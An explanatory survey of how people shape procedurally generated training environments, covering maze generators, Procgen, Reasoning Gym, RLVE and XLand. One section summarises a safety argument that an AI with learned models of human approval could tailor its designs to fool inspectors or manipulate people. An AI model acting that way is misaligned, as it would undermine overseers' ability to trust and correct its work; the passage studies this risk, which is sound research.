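# Human design choices in procedurally generated and open-ended training environments

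## What an environment generator is and what people decide about it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulator, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what it does. Over many attempts, actions that led to reward become more frequent. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reported on a $5 billion London start-up that hopes to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn's definition of the method specifies that the person who trains the model sets the reward, which shorter definitions tend to omit.

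Many agents now train in environments that a program, called an environment generator, produces by the million. The human choices are in the generator's rules, which makes them harder to find than in a hand-built game, where someone drew every wall.

### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

In a simple example, an agent moves through a ten-by-ten grid in which some cells are walls. It starts in one open cell and has to reach a goal in another. At every step it receives an observation, such as the few cells directly in front of it, and picks an action (turn left, turn right or move forward). Its policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what it has observed into a probability for each action. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 100 steps, the attempt ends with a reward of 0.

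Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over an attempt. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in mazes of this kind. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, they write the return as the sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.95, an agent that reaches the goal at step 10 earns 0.60, and one that reaches it at step 30 earns 0.21. The designer's choice of γ therefore leads the agent to prefer short routes.

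A level is one particular arrangement of walls, start and goal. An agent that trains on a single level can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, which fails as soon as a wall shifts. Procedural generation is the standard remedy. *DiscoGen* (2026), which applies the idea to machine learning research tasks, defines it as creating levels automatically, according to rules, with a few configuration variables defining each one. An agent trained on a wide range of levels has to learn something that works across them.

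The generator's random choices all follow from a seed, a number that produces the same level each time it is used. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints a minimal example, a word-guessing game in a short piece of Python with two functions. The `reset` function takes a seed and picks a secret word from a list of four. The `step` function takes a guess, returns letter-by-letter feedback, and gives a reward of 1 for the right word and 0 for anything else, with a limit of six guesses. A million seeds would still produce only four levels, so a paper that reports its number of seeds as a measure of variety may be overstating that variety.

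The maze generator can produce far more levels. There are 100 places for the goal, 99 for the start, and 98 remaining cells that are each wall or floor, so the level space (the set of all levels the generator could produce) holds 100 × 99 × 2^98 levels, about 3 × 10^33. But these levels differ only in the positions of the goal, start and walls. Every one is a ten-by-ten grid with a single goal and no doors, keys or opponents.

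Some method must then select which of these levels the agent trains on. Domain randomization draws them at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's ability. A curriculum varies the order and frequency of levels, often moving from easy to hard. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) separates open-loop generation, which ignores the agent's performance, from closed-loop generation, which adapts to it.

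Dennis and colleagues named the task of choosing levels to suit the current agent "unsupervised environment design" and introduced a compact notation for it. Θ stands for the free parameters of the environment, here the positions of the walls, goal and start. An environment policy Λ takes the agent's current policy as input and returns a probability distribution over settings of Θ. Under domain randomization, Λ returns the same uniform distribution for every agent, while under an adaptive method the distribution changes as the agent improves. In both cases the developer supplies Θ, the actions, the observations and the reward, and the algorithm works within those limits.

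The same division of labour appears in recent work with language models. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model reviews its own results after each round of training and reconfigures the generator for the next. The generator produces grid maps with holes, on which several agents must avoid getting in each other's way. People chose the three quantities that the model can set for each map size: the share of training levels at that size, the fraction of cells that are holes, and the fraction of levels in which some agent has to wait.

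### How much human intuition should go in

The most ambitious form of environment generation is open-ended training, which is meant to keep producing new, learnable tasks with no fixed end point. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, presented an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. They argued that the path from present machine learning to human-level intelligence may run through intermediate problems, or stepping stones, that don't resemble the goal and that nobody can list in advance. They therefore hoped for an approach that "relies less upon our own intuitions about the right stepping stones". Their precedent is natural evolution, which produced both the problem of reaching leaves high up in trees and a solution, the giraffe.

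Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *OMNI* that designers must deliberately build in human intuition about which tasks are worth learning. A sufficiently large task space contains endless tasks that an agent can learn but that aren't worth learning, such as rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Researchers have tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty or diversity, but Zhang and colleagues argue that optimising a formula tends to produce tasks that score well and are still trivial. They propose asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because it has learned from human writing what people find interesting or boring.

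Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, three of the four people who wrote *OMNI*, also co-wrote the POET paper, and the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A designer can decline to list the stepping stones and still supply the preferences an algorithm uses to choose among them. The designer then still influences the tasks, but through those preferences. A reader told only that a system "generates its own tasks" can't tell whether human influence has shrunk or only moved in this way.

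Recent claims that generators require little human input also need scrutiny. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) reports better learning with "minimal human intervention at the beginning of the process". An expert in reinforcement learning first builds the environment from which all the variants descend, and how minimal this intervention is depends on how much that environment already determines. Liu and colleagues go further and have a language model write whole environments as code, arguing that older methods search small, fixed design spaces. They found that grounding the model in documents from a large text corpus was one of the components critical to success. Mostly human writing therefore took over part of the role of the hand-made parameters they had dropped. The question also has financial stakes, as Liu and colleagues cite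 reports that major laboratories are considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for training environments.

### Training without human data as a safety measure

Some safety researchers care about the amount of human content in training for a different reason. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged caution about advanced AI systems that contain models of people, meaning learned representations of what humans want, approve of or believe. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design before building it. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. But a system that has learned what people approve of may have fitted the design to the inspectors, which makes their approval weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a small change could turn a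 system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them, so ordinary programming errors become more dangerous.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest favouring lines of research that make models of humans less likely to arise. For example, they write that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. They acknowledge that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. The safety benefit of generated environments therefore depends on how much the levels reveal about their designers' thinking. Still, the argument requires only that the agent learn less about people, and a maze that reflects its designer's corridor preferences contains much less information than a record of human psychology.

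*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a later conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah held that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on what people want the system to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from, so a system for physics needs little of it and a system for sales needs a lot. He also objected that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of how the system reasons, because an agent under such oversight is likely to learn about its overseers. Garrabrant answered that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that researchers had neglected manipulation, which deserved some of their effort. On Shah's view, an agent trained in a generated world stays ignorant of people only as long as nobody gives it work that involves them, and much of the work people would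 pay for does.

Handing design to an algorithm also carries a safety risk. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, a proposal for algorithms that would themselves produce general AI, concedes that people have less control over such a process than over a machine they build piece by piece. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) frames the problem as whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of an open-ended system. If people put fewer of their own ideas into an environment, the agent may know less about people, and fewer people may understand its training.

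Others favour learning from experience for reasons that have little to do with safety. According to Fortune (2026), David Silver, who founded the start-up in Kahn's report, has argued that only reinforcement learning can lead to an AI that could one day surpass human knowledge.

### Six decisions in building a maze generator

Anyone who builds a generator has to decide six things, even if only by accepting a default setting: what may vary and what is fixed, how the generator first draws levels, what earns reward, which levels to keep for training, what counts as new or interesting, and how to test the result.

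In the maze, the walls, start and goal can vary, while the grid size and the agent's moves and field of view are fixed. Suppose the designer also fixes the goal in the top right corner, perhaps to save effort. An agent that has learned to head for that corner then earns the same return as one that has learned to look for the goal. Because this is true on every level in the level space, further training on those levels won't separate the two.

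The base distribution is the set of probabilities with which the generator draws levels before any selection, and it can matter as much as the level space. If each cell is a wall with probability one half, most levels have no route from the start to the goal, while at one in twenty most are nearly empty rooms. Dennis and colleagues point out that placing obstacles uniformly at random is unlikely to produce walls, let alone a maze. A designer who wants corridors can use a carving algorithm that guarantees a route, but the common ones leave exactly one route between any two points, so an agent trained on them never has to choose between a longer and a shorter route.

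Designers get the reward wrong even in a maze, where it looks simple. A reward of 1 at the goal is sparse, since an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it receives anything. A designer might therefore add 0.05 for every newly visited cell. Visiting 40 new cells then gives a total of 2 before discounting, twice the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent will learn to explore thoroughly and reach the goal late.

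Designers next choose an admission criterion, the rule that decides which generated levels the agent trains on. Plain domain randomization admits every level, including impossible ones. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, that evolves mazes and maze-solvers together. It keeps a maze if at least one solver can solve it, and keeps a solver if it can solve at least one maze. This excludes impossible mazes, but it also discards any maze slightly beyond the current solvers, even one that some solver could master with a little practice. Wang and colleagues designed POET's rule to keep such cases.

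Measuring novelty requires deciding which differences matter. If the measure is the number of cells in which two mazes differ, a mirror image can count as very new, even though solving it takes the same skill with left and right swapped. If the measure is the length of the shortest route, the mirror image correctly counts as old, but so does a very different maze whose route happens to be the same length. *OMNI* replaces the formula with a language model's judgement, learned from human text, which handles more cases but is harder to inspect.

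People still make design choices about testing when an algorithm has chosen every training level. Tests on new seeds from the same generator show only whether the agent has learned to handle the kinds of levels that generator produces. To test more than this, Dennis and colleagues included three mazes that a person had designed to be challenging, among them a labyrinth. They used a separate set of validation environments to choose the training settings for this comparison. The success rates they report therefore measure how well an agent handles mazes that a person considers hard, after tuning towards that kind of test.

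## Writing a level generator by hand: Procgen

Procgen Benchmark is a set of 16 small video games, each with its own hand-written level generator. OpenAI released it in December 2019 to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't trained on, and now does little more than fix bugs in the code. Its designers wrote down their aims, and other researchers later exposed settings that had been hidden in the code, so a reader can compare the aims with the result.

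### The design criteria

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2020) lists eight criteria for the games. One is variety, for which the generators get "maximal freedom, subject to basic design constraints", and most of the other seven criteria are constraints.

The games imitate old arcade games such as Pac-Man and Frogger, so an agent does well mainly by spotting the important objects on the screen and moving in time. All 16 games use the same 15 actions, a few of which do nothing in some games, and show the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The designers also kept the need for memory low, so an agent can usually act on the current image alone. These choices let a researcher run one agent design on every game, but they exclude classes of task such as following written instructions.

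Cobbe and colleagues calibrated the games so that their baseline, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes significant progress in 200 million steps, or about 24 hours on one graphics processor. They call this number arbitrary, though it follows the custom for Atari games. An easy mode needs about an eighth of the computing. Procgen's "hard" label is therefore relative to the algorithms of 2019 and a day of computing. It also describes a whole distribution of levels, and individual levels vary a great deal in difficulty.

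People also made the art from which the generators select characters and backgrounds. OpenAI's release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), credits several game artists.

### Maze, Jumper and CoinRun

In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The generator picks a size from 3×3 to 25×25, each equally likely, and then builds the maze with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every room walled off from its neighbours and goes through the walls in random order, removing a wall only if there is not yet a route between the rooms on either side. In a three-by-three block of rooms, for example, it removes eight of the 12 inner walls, because each removal joins two separate regions and nine regions need eight joins to become one. All the rooms end up connected, so every maze is solvable without a further check.

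Drawing the size first makes small mazes common in Maze's base distribution. A generator that drew evenly from all possible mazes would almost never produce a small one, because nine rooms allow only 192 different mazes of this kind and the larger sizes allow vastly more. Small mazes help an untrained agent, since it can find the cheese by chance as it wanders.

Kruskal's algorithm, like the carving algorithms mentioned in the introduction, leaves only one route between any two rooms. For Chaser, the game modelled on Pac-Man, Cobbe and colleagues run the same algorithm, then remove walls until no dead ends remain, presumably because a player with enemies close behind would die in one.

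Jumper, in which a rabbit looks for a carrot in a cave-like world, needed more repairs. The generator makes the caves by reshaping a maze-like pattern with a cellular automaton, a rule that repeatedly fills or empties each cell according to its neighbours. A typical rule fills a cell when at least five of the eight cells around it are solid. The results look more natural than a maze, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the rabbit can reach the carrot. The rabbit can climb a wall with irregular ledges but may get stuck at a long smooth one, so the generator roughens long vertical edges. It never puts two obstacles side by side, because together they could block a passage. It also prunes paths that don't lead to the carrot, except in a special mode for testing memory, and a compass on the screen shows the carrot's direction and distance. As a result, an agent trained in Jumper gets little practice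 in recovering from a wrong turning.

Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable. Jumper may fall short of that, because in about 7% of its levels the rabbit starts on top of an enemy or the carrot, and the attempt ends after one step whatever the agent does. If more than one in seven of these starts is on an enemy, fewer than 99% of Jumper's levels are solvable. OpenAI did not fix the fault, so that new results would stay comparable with published ones.

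Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, the oldest of the games, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The generator uses the seed to draw a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. But the character always starts at the far left, the coin always lies at the far right, and the only reward comes from taking the coin. An agent that reaches the right-hand end therefore also reaches the coin, whatever the seed. Later experiments showed that agents trained this way can keep running right when the coin is elsewhere.

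The same paper includes a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random across the level. Agents had to explore and sometimes backtrack, and training took about 6 billion steps to converge, while the standard CoinRun experiments used 256 million. The levels were also larger, so the coins' positions explain only part of the increase. Still, the fixed coin made CoinRun easier to learn, and Cobbe and colleagues wrote that they had designed the game to be tractable for existing algorithms.

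### How many levels an agent needs

For the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels from the same generator. With 100 levels, their agent solved 99% of the levels it had trained on and 67% of new ones. They ran a similar test with RandomMazes, a maze game in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The shares of new levels solved were:

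| Training levels | CoinRun | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 74% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 78% |
| 8,000 | 97% | 83% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 99% |

The agent came close to its best performance with 8,000 training levels in CoinRun, but needed about 128,000 in the mazes. A builder therefore can't assume that the number of levels sufficient for one game will be enough for another. The neural network also matters, since an older, simpler one solved only 88% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000.

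Cobbe and colleagues later repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games, with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. According to OpenAI, agents need fewer levels, 500 to 1,000, to start generalising at all. The standard Procgen test uses 500 levels, which leaves room for better algorithms to show an improvement.

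In many games the agents also did better on their training levels as the number of levels grew, whereas models that learn from labelled examples often do worse on their training data as the set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the agents' improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which a varied set of levels teaches skills that carry over from one level to another. In another test that fits this explanation, they picked one difficult level by hand from each of eight games and trained on that level alone. PPO scored zero on all eight after 200 million steps, because an agent that acts at random almost never finds the reward there.

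Many video games present their levels in a fixed order, and Cobbe and colleagues tested how that affects learning. Each attempt began on the same first level, moved to the same second level after a success, and ended at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. But tests on random sequences showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general, despite steady progress in their training scores. The games were in easy mode, so their difficulty is unlikely to explain the result.

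*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that limited entrants to 200 training levels per game and 8 million steps. The best entry scored 0.61 on new levels, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. The same team scored 0.77 in a separate track with unlimited levels. The organisers hid four extra games from entrants but trained each entry on them before testing it. The contest therefore measured how well a learning method works on an unfamiliar game, without requiring any agent to transfer skills between games.

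### What a score of 0 or 1 means

The competition scores are normalised returns, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced to average over games with different rewards. The formula is (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R is the agent's average return in a game, and R_min and R_max are meant to mark the bottom and top of the useful range.

Cobbe and colleagues found R_min by training an agent with its view of the screen blanked out and recording its score. In 11 of the games, R_max follows from the rules. For three others, they generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available. StarPilot and FruitBot had no obvious practical maximum, so they trained PPO for 8 billion steps with larger batches, watched it play, judged it very close to optimal and used its score as R_max. In those two games, a normalized score of 1 means matching that agent, and a better agent could exceed it.

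R_min also shows how much reward an agent can get in each game without seeing anything. The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 and R_min is 5, so a blind agent gets the coin on about half the levels, probably by running right and jumping. In Maze, on the hard setting, R_min is 4 out of 10, which fits the large share of small mazes. In Jumper it is 1 out of 10. A raw return of 8 therefore normalizes to 0.60 in CoinRun, 0.67 in Maze and 0.78 in Jumper. Anyone who builds a generator can run the same test, and a high score for the blind agent is a warning sign that much of the reward can be earned without looking.

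### Many levels, few kinds of level

A Procgen user could choose the mode and the seeds, but couldn't tell from a seed what level it would produce. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote the code to expose the parameters behind the levels, including the agent's speed, the rewards, the map size and the time limit. They counted more than 200 parameters, although they gave the number as over 100 in a later paper. They also found that some easy-mode levels were harder than some hard-mode levels.

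With these parameters visible, we can count kinds of level separately from individual levels. *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024) does this for Leaper, a game modelled on Frogger in which the player crosses lanes of traffic and then lanes of river. The original Procgen paper describes the numbers of road and water lanes as positively correlated. In easy mode they are identical, with zero, one, two or three of each. A million seeds vary the timing of cars and logs, but every level has one of these four layouts. In Ninja, a game about jumping between ledges, easy mode ties the range of gap sizes to the frequency of bombs. The widest gaps occur only in levels with the highest bomb probability, so a poor score on those levels doesn't show whether the gaps or the bombs caused it.

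Tan and colleagues then changed the set of layouts in Leaper. With the original four, the agent's learning had still not concentrated on the three-lane levels after 25 million steps. With six intermediate layouts added, such as two roads and one river lane, it began to shift towards those levels after about 2 million. Allowing all 16 combinations also helped, but less than allowing ten. In CoinRun, removing one group of levels stalled learning altogether, while removing another improved the overall score, possibly because those levels were too hard to teach the agent much. More variety therefore helps when it adds levels between those the agent can already solve and those it can't yet solve.

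Equal probabilities also don't produce equal amounts of training data. Leaper draws its four layouts equally often, but levels on which the agent spends longer supply more steps. In Ninja, most steps came from hard levels for most of training, even while the agent was learning mainly from easier ones. Tan and colleagues quantify this mismatch with an efficiency, E = Σ p_c · l_c / max l_c, where p_c is the share of steps from levels of kind c and l_c is the average training loss per step on those levels, a rough measure of how much the agent still has to learn from them. If 80% of steps come from hard levels with a loss of 0.1, and 20% from easy levels with a loss of 0.5, E is 0.36. Changing the time limit can change E, although a designer may think of it as a minor setting.

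### Hand-written generators for language models

Researchers now write generators like these to train language models, using text puzzles instead of arcade games. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present more than 100 generators, each with a program that checks the answers to provide the reward. They sorted the puzzles into categories that "mirror the abstractions humans rely on when solving problems", such as algebra, logic and games.

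One of the generators makes a grid maze much like the example in the introduction, and the model has to give the shortest route. By default, the generator uses five to eight rows and columns and blocks each cell with probability 0.4. Many of these grids have no route. Procgen's designers worked to remove unsolvable levels, but here the model has to recognise them and answer "infeasible".

Stojanovski and colleagues also chose an easy and a hard setting for each generator they used to test existing models. Some of their values are:

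| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with complex numbers | parts from −10 to 10 | parts from −100 to 100 |
| Counting primes | numbers from 1 to 10,000 | numbers from 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Game of Life | 10×10 grid, one step | 50×50 grid, two steps |
| Caesar cipher | 3 to 20 words | 15 to 25 words |
| Simple integration | 2 to 5 terms | 3 to 4 terms |

Accuracy fell sharply from easy to hard. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 72 percentage points on code and 34 on graph problems, and Stojanovski and colleagues concluded that such models have shallow competencies. The difficulty settings make that conclusion less certain. The hard Game of Life has 25 times as many cells as the easy one, so a model that can apply the rule correctly may still make mistakes while copying out 2,500 cells. And if the integration generator draws the number of terms uniformly, its easy and hard problems both average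 3.5 terms. *TRON* (2026), a collection of visual reasoning environments, includes an audit that checks before training whether the higher difficulty settings are harder for the model.

Training on the puzzles also improves performance on other tasks, but unevenly. After 600 training steps on the mathematical generators, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by half a point on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model trained on algorithmic puzzles gained 29 points on algebra.

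In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 such environments by hand and adjusted the difficulty to the model's performance. Each environment has a whole-number difficulty that starts at 0. Its designers based most of the ordering on the structure of the problems. For example, a model that can sort N + 1 numbers can also sort N. When the model answers at least 90% of the hardest current problems correctly, the maximum difficulty rises by one. A sliding window then drops the easiest problems so that they don't crowd out the rest. People still choose the accuracy at which a model moves on to harder problems. Stojanovski and colleagues had used 70% in a similar test, in which the model spelled words backwards.

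The comparison with fixed difficulty supports the adaptive rule. On sorting problems, the model stopped learning from a narrow range of easy settings once it had mastered them, while a very wide range used much of the compute on problems at the wrong difficulty. A single setting also could not suit every environment. After 400 steps of joint training, the maximum difficulty reached ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others, because each defines its own scale.

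Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training on more kinds of level helps, as distinct from training on more levels. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and measured accuracy on 50 unseen ones. Accuracy rose consistently with the number of environments, even though a single environment can produce unlimited problems. The same people wrote the training and test environments, so both sets may reflect their habits. But training on all 400 environments also raised a model's average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

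Writing 400 environments took considerable expert labour, and Zeng and colleagues tried to have language models do some of it, but the results were often unreliable. For example, the models struggled to design problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as Sudoku. *SCALER* (2026) automatically converts existing programming problems into environments. This needs no hand-written generator for each task, but the people who set the original problems still determine the subject matter.

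## Defining a language of tasks: XLand

Procgen's generators vary the map, but each game keeps the same human-written rules on every level. XLand, a 3D environment built at DeepMind, varies the rules too. A program composes each player's goal from a small fixed vocabulary, so it can produce games that nobody has thought of. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on about 700,000 such games. It could then earn reward in games outside its training set, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

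XLand's designers chose the vocabulary, the ways of combining its words and the rules for selecting which games the agent plays, but they didn't pick the 700,000 games one by one. Some of their choices are visible in what the agent can and can't do.

### Worlds, goals and other players

Stooke and colleagues call a level a "task" and write it as x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)). The world w consists of the terrain and the starting position of everything in it. Each g is one player's goal, and each π is the policy of one of the other players. The other players are part of the definition because they change what the agent should do. For example, if an agent can score with either a purple or a yellow sphere and a rival carries off the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow one.

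The terrain is a grid of tiles. Each tile is a flat piece at one of six heights, a ramp, or a diagonal piece. The Wave Function Collapse algorithm fills the grid one location at a time and, after each choice, rules out neighbouring tiles that wouldn't connect. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. The program then varies the lighting and the proportions of the tiles, and scatters objects in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab).

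Each of up to three players carries one gadget. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it started. An attempt always lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

Four relations describe what can be true in a world:

| Relation | When it is true |
|---|---|
| near(a, b) | a and b are at most a metre apart (a player is 1.65 metres tall) |
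| see(a, b) | b is in player a's field of view or, if a is an object, nothing blocks the line between the two |
| on(a, b) | a player or object a touches the top of a floor of colour b |
| hold(a, b) | player a is holding object b |

A relation with its blanks filled in, such as near(purple sphere, opponent), is a condition that is either true or false at any moment. Conditions joined by "and" make an option, and options joined by "or" make a goal. For example:

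g = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄)

Suppose φ₁ is "I hold a purple sphere", φ₂ is "I am near a yellow sphere", φ₃ is "I see an opponent" and φ₄ is "the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere". The player can then score by carrying the purple sphere to the yellow one, or by standing near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it.

The reward at each step is r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s), where φᵢⱼ is the j-th condition of option i and is 1 when true and 0 when false. The reward is therefore 1 if every condition in at least one option holds, and 0 otherwise. Meeting two of an option's three conditions earns no partial reward. Before discounting, the return is the number of steps, out of 900, on which the goal held.

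This format can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over the available conditions. However, every condition concerns the present moment, so the grammar cannot express "touch the red floor and then the blue one".

### Playground games in the same vocabulary

Hide and seek is defined by one condition per player. The seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). If the seeker has the hider in view for 300 of the 900 steps, the seeker earns 300 and the hider 600. Scoring starts at the first step, so the hider gets no head start.

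Rock-paper-scissors needs more. Both players have the same goal, which has three options:

- hold the yellow sphere while the opponent holds neither the yellow nor the purple one;
- hold the purple sphere while the opponent holds neither the purple nor the black one;
- hold the black sphere while the opponent holds neither the black nor the yellow one.

Purple therefore beats yellow, black beats purple and yellow beats black. The game has three options of three conditions each and six distinct conditions in all, the most that Stooke and colleagues allowed in their automatically generated test games. They set these limits so that people could understand a game quickly.

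They also wrote versions of capture the flag, king of the hill, tag and football. It isn't surprising that so many familiar games fit, since people explain such games to each other in terms of seeing, holding and standing on things. A vocabulary of forces and distances could describe the same physical events, but the games it could describe in short sentences would be different.

### What 10^37 games amount to

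The appendix lists all 212 conditions in use, and the total can be reconstructed from the players, objects and floor colours. Goals can involve nine objects, because none involves a slab. Two players and nine objects give 18 conditions with "hold". Pairs of objects and player-object pairs give 54 with "near". "See" gives 74, because a player seeing a cube is counted separately from a cube having a clear line to a player. "On" gives 66, from 11 players and objects and six floor colours. The text gives five floor colours, but the list has six, and only six produce 212. The list has no condition for one player being near another, so no goal can directly require a player to stay near another player.

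Choosing three conditions out of 212 gives 1,565,620 possible options. A goal with three options can take about 3.8 × 10^18 forms, and two players with a goal each give 1.5 × 10^37 games, which matches the published figure of more than 10^37. This estimate is rough because it counts the same options in a different order as a different goal and leaves out negated conditions. Correcting for both gives about 1 × 10^41 games, though some of them include physically impossible combinations of conditions.

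Stooke and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the number of usable worlds. Taking every other tile of a nine-by-nine world in each direction gives a five-by-five grid. Each of those 25 tiles can have one of six heights, which makes 6^25, or about 3 × 10^19, arrangements. In a random sample, about 0.07% of arrangements let a player get from any tile to any other. The remaining tiles can link these 25 without creating dead ends, so there are at least 2 × 10^16 usable layouts.

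Numbers this large show that nobody specified the games individually and that an agent can't memorise them all, but they are much weaker evidence of variety. Removing yellow objects leaves 128 conditions, and the same sum then gives 1.6 × 10^33 games. That is about 9,000 times fewer, yet players need the same skills as before. Stooke and colleagues expect colour to have a negligible effect on difficulty, and when they keep test games out of training, they treat two games as the same if swapping colours turns one into the other. Adding a relation for "earlier", however, would allow kinds of task that no number of colours can provide.

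The agent's 700,000 training games are also a tiny fraction of 10^37. What it learned depends on which games those were, and therefore on the base distribution and the admission criterion.

### How XLand draws its games and worlds

Drawing conditions at random produced a lopsided set of games, almost none of them fully competitive. Stooke and colleagues take all the combinations of true and false conditions in which at least one player scores, and define a game's competitiveness as the share in which some other player doesn't. Hide and seek has a competitiveness of 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal has 0.

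They therefore wrote a search procedure that starts from a random game and edits it, for instance by copying an option from one player's goal to the other's and negating it, until the game is close to a target level of competitiveness and balance, which measures whether one side has an advantage. The evaluation set takes equal numbers of games from each band of these two properties. It is uniform over the properties, but people selected them because they matter in game design.

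A separate process selected the worlds. An agent whose only goal was to be near a yellow cube trained in a set of worlds that began with one open room. The program repeatedly altered a world and kept the new version if the agent succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but in fewer than half of them. Sampling from the whole history of this process gave terrain that ranged from simple to intricate. Stooke and colleagues then added worlds with a central island or door-like bottlenecks, because they had rarely seen these appear. They describe the aim as "uniform coverage of interesting world and game features" and drew candidates for training in a similar way.

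In XLand's training worlds, no part of the terrain could permanently trap a player. Some of the hand-written tests, however, had a chasm between the agent and an object it had to reach, with no way out for anyone who fell in. The agents fell in and stayed there. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they can't get trapped, which is a reasonable lesson from their training worlds but would mislead them in most other environments.

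### Which tasks the agent trains on

Most candidate tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent, so XLand filters them. The agent attempts each candidate ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. If R is the agent's return and C the control's, the task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

- Pr(R > s) < p, which removes tasks the agent already does well;
- Pr(R > C + d) > q, which removes tasks where the agent does no better than chance;
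- the average of C is below c, which removes tasks where random behaviour earns enough.

Stooke and colleagues give example values for the thresholds. With s = 450 and p = 0.1, a single attempt above 450 excludes the task. With d = 2 and q = 0.9, the agent has to beat the control by more than 2 in all ten attempts. Even with q at 0, it has to do so at least once, so a task on which the agent currently succeeds once in 100 attempts would pass only about 10% of the time, however useful it might be to practise.

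People wrote the form of these conditions, but a second algorithm, population-based training, adjusts their thresholds during training. Several agents learn in parallel, each with its own thresholds. Every 100 million steps, the algorithm looks for a pair in which one agent clearly outperforms the other. It then copies the stronger agent's network and thresholds to the weaker one and randomly changes some of the copied values, such as by raising or lowering p by 0.1.

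This arrangement needs a definition of "outperforms", and the definition reflects the designers' preferences. Stooke and colleagues divide each return by an estimate of the best that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve on that goal. Averaging raw returns wouldn't work, because an excellent player might earn 800 in one task and 50 in another. They then sort the results from worst to best and take the percentiles from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more. The tuning algorithm compares only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

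Suppose agent A scores 0.6 on every task, while agent B scores 1 on 85% of tasks and 0 on the rest. B has the higher average, 0.85, and leads at the 50th percentile, but A leads at the 10th percentile with 0.6 to B's 0. Neither agent is therefore considered better, and neither replaces the other. Percentiles above the 50th don't count, so very high scores on a minority of tasks don't affect the comparison. This follows from a stated and defensible preference for broad ability over narrow competence. Somebody who wanted a specialist would have written a different score and ended up with different thresholds and training tasks.

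The filter made a large difference to learning. In an experiment of 20 billion steps per agent, Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the normalised score at the 10th percentile:

| Change | Approximate drop in score |
|---|---|
| Fixed settings for eight agents instead of population-based training | 20% |
| A standard network instead of one built around the goal format | 30% |
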